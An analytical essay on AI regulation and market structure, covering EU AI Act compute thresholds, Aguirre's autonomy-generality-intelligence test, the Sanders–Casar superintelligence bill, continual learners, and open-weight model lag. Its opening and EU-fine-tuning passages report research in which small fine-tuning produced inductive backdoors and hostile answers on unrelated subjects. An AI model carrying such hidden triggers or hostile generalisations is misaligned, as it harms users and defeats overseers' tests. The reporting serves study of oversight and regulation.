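Training on harmless facts can also change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned a model to use outdated names for birds. In unrelated conversations, it then behaved as though it were the 19th century, for example by naming the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. It would still have passed a test on the bird names. A continual learner takes in new facts all the time, so its overseers would have to predict what each set of facts suggests about the date, the user or the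 system's own role.

Drexler's approach still offers some protection. If a company's software sends a model only programming requests and uses only the code that comes back, how the model would answer questions about ruling the world will never matter, though the insecure code it writes still will. A developer who sells a fine-tuned model as a specialist therefore has to restrict its inputs and outputs as well as train it on one job, and should test it on subjects it isn't expected to encounter.

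### The EU's definition of a general-purpose model

If a wide range makes AI harder to oversee, lawmakers might want stricter rules for general systems, like those in the European Union's AI Act. The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other products. This definition is close to the meaning of range used here, but it doesn't set a number of tasks that counts as a wide range.

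The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can produce language, or produce images or video from text. The EU's AI Act itself presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", which the developer must assess and reduce.

By a common estimate, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so some of the models discussed earlier can be compared with the lower threshold.

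| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Above 10²³? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ | Yes |
| BloombergGPT | 50 billion | 569 billion | 1.7 × 10²³ | Yes |
| A hypothetical cognitive core | 3 billion | 5 trillion | 0.9 × 10²³ | No |
| The *Deep Ignorance* models | 6.9 billion | 550 billion | 0.2 × 10²³ | No |

The computation threshold would classify a model built for finance as general and leave out a small general learner. The amount of computation used to train a model is only loosely related to how many jobs it can do. Computation is still a practical measure because a developer can calculate it before training begins, whereas nobody can list everything a model can do.

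The Commission recognises that its compute threshold is only a guide. In its guidelines, it gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ operations to transcribe speech. The model produces language and is well over the threshold, but the Commission classes it as narrow because it can only transcribe. Regulators therefore still have to judge how wide a range of tasks a model can do in difficult cases, as the Act's definition requires.

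The guidelines are weaker on fine-tuning. A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties for the new version only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. If the 6,000 insecure programming examples averaged 500 tokens each, they came to 3 million tokens. For a model trained on as much text as GPT-3, a third of the training would be 100 billion tokens, about 33,000 times as many. So a change far too small to count under this rule can make a model give hostile answers on subjects unrelated to its task. The rule spares small companies paperwork each time they adapt a model, but it relies on small amounts of training having small effects. Separate rules apply if the company uses the modified model, whether specialised or general, for something the Act classes as high-risk, such as choosing whom to hire.

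### Aguirre's three properties

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, proposed a different test in his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He considers AI most dangerous when it combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and would encourage tools that have only one or two of these. For example, a protein predictor is very capable but narrow and passive, and a self-driving car is autonomous and capable but only drives.

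Aguirre would make requirements stricter with each property a system has. Systems strong in all three would face the toughest approval process, and their developers would be liable for harm even if they hadn't been careless. Aguirre would also ban any system that took more than 10²⁷ operations to train or that performs more than 10²⁰ per second in use.

This has an advantage over the EU's definition, because autonomy matters for oversight and computation is a poor measure of it. It also answers Gwern's argument that competition turns tools into agents, because the law can make the most dangerous kind of agent illegal or expensive.

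The main objection is that customers can add a property that a product lacks. A general model that only answers questions has two of the three, and a customer can supply the third with a short program that runs the model in a loop and gives it access to email and a bank account. The regulator would then have to inspect millions of customers' set-ups as well as a few developers. Narrow services raise the same difficulty, since each might pass inspection while a collection of them has all three properties.

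Limits on computation avoid some of this, because a few data centres are easier to inspect. But as training methods improve, the same amount of computation produces more capable systems every year, so a limit that excludes dangerous systems today may permit them later unless lawmakers keep lowering it.

### "Precursor" traits in the Sanders–Casar bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules in place. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly by range and partly by particular abilities. The definition covers a system that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that "can easily be modified" to do so. It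 also covers a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, whatever its range.

The bill would also ban systems with any one of six "precursor" traits, defined as those that "could lead to" superintelligence. One is the ability to automate or greatly speed up AI research, and another concerns hacking into computers. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or use such a system, even inside a company.

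Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in a libertarian magazine, objects that the bill would cover systems already in use. The sponsors said in September that current models can hack computers and automate research. The article also points out that criminal penalties would apply to reckless as well as intentional violations, and that the bill never defines "recursive self-improvement" (AI that builds better AI). In November, Casar called a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

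The bill covers current systems, but only people who want to keep those systems would object to that. Sanders and Casar want a pause, so they may have intended it. The phrase "could lead to" is a more serious problem because it has no obvious limit. For example, programs that searched for better network designs in 2017 automated part of AI research, so a prosecutor could argue that they had the trait.

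Specialised systems also fare differently under the precursor traits than under the other two approaches. In Drexler's model, narrow services automate AI research. Aguirre's test might permit every one of these services, while the Sanders–Casar bill would probably ban them. If the main danger is that AI progress becomes too fast for people to supervise, the bill is right to ignore a system's range, because narrow research tools could also make progress that fast.

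### Systems that learn after approval

A general learner that starts with few facts is a problem for any rule that judges a system at release. The system Sutskever compares to a superintelligent fifteen-year-old would fail a medical exam, know little about hacking and perhaps fall below the computation thresholds. A year later, copies of it might do all kinds of expert work. The American bill's phrase "can easily be modified" might cover this, but a court would have to decide whether learning on the job counts as modification.

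Under the EU's AI Act, a substantial change to a high-risk system normally requires a new assessment. If the system keeps learning after release, its developer can describe in advance how it will change, and changes that match the description need no new assessment. This works for a scanner that slowly adjusts to one hospital's patients, because its developer can say which settings will change and by how much. The developer of a general learner can't write such a description, because people would buy the system to learn things that nobody had listed beforehand.

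## Who would hold the capabilities?

Regulators can inspect five companies more easily than five thousand, but if only five controlled the most capable AI, those companies would have a great deal of power over everyone else. If useful AI consists of many specialised systems, many firms can each lead in their own field, though one company can also own many such systems. Google DeepMind, for example, built both AlphaFold and the leading hurricane model. If useful AI is instead a general learner that improves with use, the company with the most customers may pull ahead in every field.

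### Owners of data and expertise

A firm with a specialised system keeps its lead only while it has something its rivals can't get. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The protein structures needed to train it were public. A hospital's scans or a carmaker's recordings of near-collisions are much harder to obtain.

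Private data doesn't always give a company the better model. Bloomberg trained a model on its huge archive of financial documents, but GPT-4 did better on several financial tests. Labs can also buy expertise. A lab pays an accountant once to write practice tasks, and its model can then use the skill for every customer.

Most specialised products for office work will probably start from a general model, which gives that model's owner some power over them. The owner can raise prices, or refuse to offer fine-tuning, as OpenAI does for GPT-6 Astra. A firm can avoid this by starting from an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. How much capability it gives up depends on how far open-weight models are behind the best closed ones.

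### Drexler on pooled experience

Drexler proposed pooling the experience of many machines and gave the example of Tesla, which was then building about 100,000 cars a year with self-driving hardware. He presented pooling as an engineering advantage, but it also implies that even narrow services could end up with few owners.

With N cars, a developer gathers a given amount of experience in 1/N of the time, and each car's share of the training cost is also 1/N. A fleet also makes human help more practical. If the software needed a person's advice the first time it met each common situation, the owner of a single car would find this intolerable, but a large fleet would need the advice only once for each situation. Drexler concluded that cars that learned alone couldn't compete on performance or safety.

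The same arithmetic applies to competition between companies. Suppose each car drives 10,000 miles a year and each company spends $100 million on training.

| | Large fleet | Small fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Miles driven per year | 1 billion | 10 million |
| Meetings with a hazard that occurs once in 100 million miles | 10 a year | 1 in 10 years |
| Training cost per car | $1,000 | $100,000 |

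The smaller company has a worse product that costs more to make, so it sells fewer cars and falls further behind. Both fleets constantly meet hazards that occur every few thousand miles, so the smaller company is weak mainly on rarer events. It might make up for some of this with simulation, or by selling in a country where its rival has no cars. Otherwise, a market for a specialised service could easily end up with one or two suppliers.

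Drexler's argument applies only to systems that do similar tasks. Traffic recordings don't help a system that reads X-rays, so one company could dominate driving and another radiology.

### Patel and Sutskever on who gets the gains

A general learner might remove that limit. In his interview with Sutskever, Patel suggested that copies of one learner could take different jobs and then merge what they had learned. He later asked why the gains wouldn't all go to the first company to start this process.

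Sutskever answered that when one AI company made an advance, others scrambled to produce something similar, and competition pushed prices down. He expected the same to happen with learners, and thought companies would then settle into different niches, because "competition loves specialization." One company might be much better at some complicated area of the economy, and another at litigation.

Patel objected that a system that learns as people do could learn litigation too. Sutskever agreed, but said that a company already extremely good at litigation would have used a huge amount of computing and experience to get there, and others wouldn't want to start learning the same thing.

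This is a good reason to stay out of an occupied field, because a newcomer has to match the first company's investment and then share the customers. But the same barrier would protect a single company that got to every field first. Patel replied that niches would form only if many companies got the learner at about the same time, whereas one company with a lead could put a copy into every job. Sutskever called this a valid argument and said only that he had a strong intuition it wouldn't happen that way.

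He had given a better answer earlier in the interview, when he predicted that several such systems would appear at roughly the same time. The first one would show rivals that such a system could be built, though not how to build it. Something like this happened after OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. Several labs followed within months, some with several times less training compute, according to Epoch AI.

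Even if many companies start together, niches may not last if experience in one field helps in others. Let τ be the value of a unit of experience from elsewhere, compared with a unit from the field itself. Then

- useful experience = n(own field) + τ × n(other fields).

Suppose a legal specialist has 100 units of legal experience, while a general learner has 20 units of legal experience and 1,000 from other work. The general learner matches the specialist when τ is 0.08, because its other work is then worth 80 units of legal experience. If τ is higher, the general learner is the better legal system despite having a fifth as much legal experience, and its owner will probably win more legal customers. If τ is close to zero, merging experience just puts many separate skills into one product, and a company's experience in dentistry does little to help it compete for law firms.

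Nobody has measured τ for systems that learn on the job. Evidence from training suggests that it varies a lot, even between pairs of languages.

Customers could also slow the merging. If a supplier pools what its system learns at 500 law firms, an average firm contributes a little and gets a lot back. The best firm may lose by joining, because its corrections would improve the system its competitors use. Leading firms therefore have a reason to keep their experience to themselves, and those that do would need a model they can run and train privately.

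### The cost of staying at the frontier

Current frontier models are frozen, so merged experience can't be the main reason that few companies make them. Cost is a more obvious reason. According to Josh You, Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure was $433 million in 2023 and is growing fourfold a year, while OpenAI's is growing threefold. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, about half of it before the end of 2030. The company lost $23.3 billion on revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so a competitor needs good researchers and investors who will wait a long time for a profit.

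The chips are also concentrated in one country. Of the AI computing capacity added worldwide since 2022, 72% has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

The companies at the frontier still compete closely. In October 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch AI's index of general capability, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was close behind, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record in November. When Patel remarked that models from different companies are surprisingly similar, Sutskever attributed this to pretraining, because everyone trains on much the same data. He thought differences start to appear later in training, where companies make different choices. If he is right, built-in knowledge from public text gives no company much of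 an advantage over others that can afford the computing.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Companies that can't afford frontier training can still use open-weight models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far these models lag behind closed ones, using an index that combines many tests. For each open-weight model, he looked for the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score.

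On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

Most other estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones are longer. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the leading open-weight model matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested slightly older models than Barry's. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared eight tests with private questions to nine with public questions.

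| What the test covers | Lag of the leading open-weight models |
|---|---|
| General ability, December 2026 (Raschka) | 3 months |
| General ability, average for early 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 (Barry) | 6–7 months |
| Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro (AISI) | 4–7 months |
| Various abilities, public questions (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4–6 months |
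| Various abilities, private questions (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8–10 months |

The difference between results on public and private questions suggests that some open-weight models do well partly because their developers trained them on similar material. On real work, open-weight models may therefore be more than three months behind. Raschka also points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released. His method measures only past gaps, so the 93-day figure doesn't show how soon an open-weight model will match Claude Fable 5.2, which already scores 368.

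Still, a lag of three to ten months is short for most businesses. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own records can own the result outright, and nobody can withdraw it. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will increasingly take over repetitive automation, and that this will attract investment in efficient models for particular fields. A cheap specialised system is also most likely to pay for itself on such repetitive tasks.

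Freely available weights don't guarantee that use will be spread across many developers, though. Interconnects counts four substantive providers of closed models and many more of open models, but describes adoption of open models as "brutally concentrated".

### Copying a model and copying its experience

The lag is short partly because developers can train a model on a rival's answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens are enough to transfer much of the reasoning ability of DeepSeek's R1 to another model. At $15 per million tokens, they would cost $60,000. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, which would cost $1.5 million at the same price.

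The buyer still has to train a base model, and the copy is usually worse. A 1.5-billion-parameter copy of R1 scored 84% on MATH, a standard set of mathematics problems, compared with 97% for the original. On harder problems from the AIME contest, the copy scored 29% and the original 80%. Epoch AI guesses that copying makes up for part of a tenfold disadvantage in computing but probably not all of it. The savings can be much larger for a developer who wants only a narrow skill, so copying helps makers of specialised systems most. Copying works less well if labs keep their best models to themselves.

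A frozen model gives much the same answers in March as it did in January, so a rival that takes three months to copy it ends up about three months behind. But if the model learns from private work every day, the copy starts to go out of date at once. The rival would have to keep copying, or get comparable experience from its own customers.

Suppose the rival can't copy at all and has a share r of the leader's use. After t months, the rival has as much experience as the leader had after rt months, so

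- lag = (1 − r) × t.

A rival with a quarter of the leader's use is 9 months behind after one year and 18 months behind after two. But if each doubling of experience brings the same improvement, the difference in performance stays the same, because the rival always trails by two doublings.

Some of what a system learns from private work would be useful to any customer, such as a better way to search legal records. That knowledge affects the system's answers, so a rival could copy part of it by asking the right questions. Other details matter to only one customer, such as which of its suppliers send late invoices. A rival has little use for them, and a well-run provider would keep them confidential anyway. But they help the provider keep that customer, who would otherwise have to teach a new system from the beginning.

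The strength of this hold depends on where the system keeps what it has learned. A customer can take written notes to another provider, whose model can read them, but changes to a closed model's weights stay with its owner. Learning by reading and taking notes therefore leaves more power with customers than learning that changes the weights, even if both work equally well.

### Signs of growing concentration

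Contracts may give the earliest warning that capabilities are concentrating in one developer. A developer that wants to learn from its customers' experience could offer them a discount for permission to train on their work, then forbid them to give the same records to a competitor or take the system's notes with them if they switch. Permission alone would be less worrying, because customers could grant it to several developers. According to Interconnects, closed labs could pull ahead in one technical area, possibly by training directly on user feedback. Developers of open-weight models get no such feedback from customers who download a model and run it on their own computers.

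A widening lag would be another sign, but only if researchers measure it the same way each time. October's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag in cybersecurity isn't directly comparable with AISI's four to seven months, because the two organisations used different tests. Raschka's series is measured more consistently and doesn't show a steady rise. On the day their weights came out, Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130, Kimi K3 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64. Ergo was 175 days behind, but it was never the best open-weight model. The lag also grows by a day every day until the next release, so a single measurement can mislead.

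A long lead by one model in unrelated fields such as litigation, chip design and radiology would be more serious. The cause could be more computing or a better training method, which rivals have so far been able to match or copy. Researchers could test whether experience was responsible by comparing fields where the leading company has most of the customers with fields where it has few. An advantage from experience should be largest where the company has the most customers, while one from computing should appear in both. No current model dominates in this way. First place on Epoch AI's index changed within weeks in autumn 2026, and specialised systems still lead in hurricane forecasting and protein structure.
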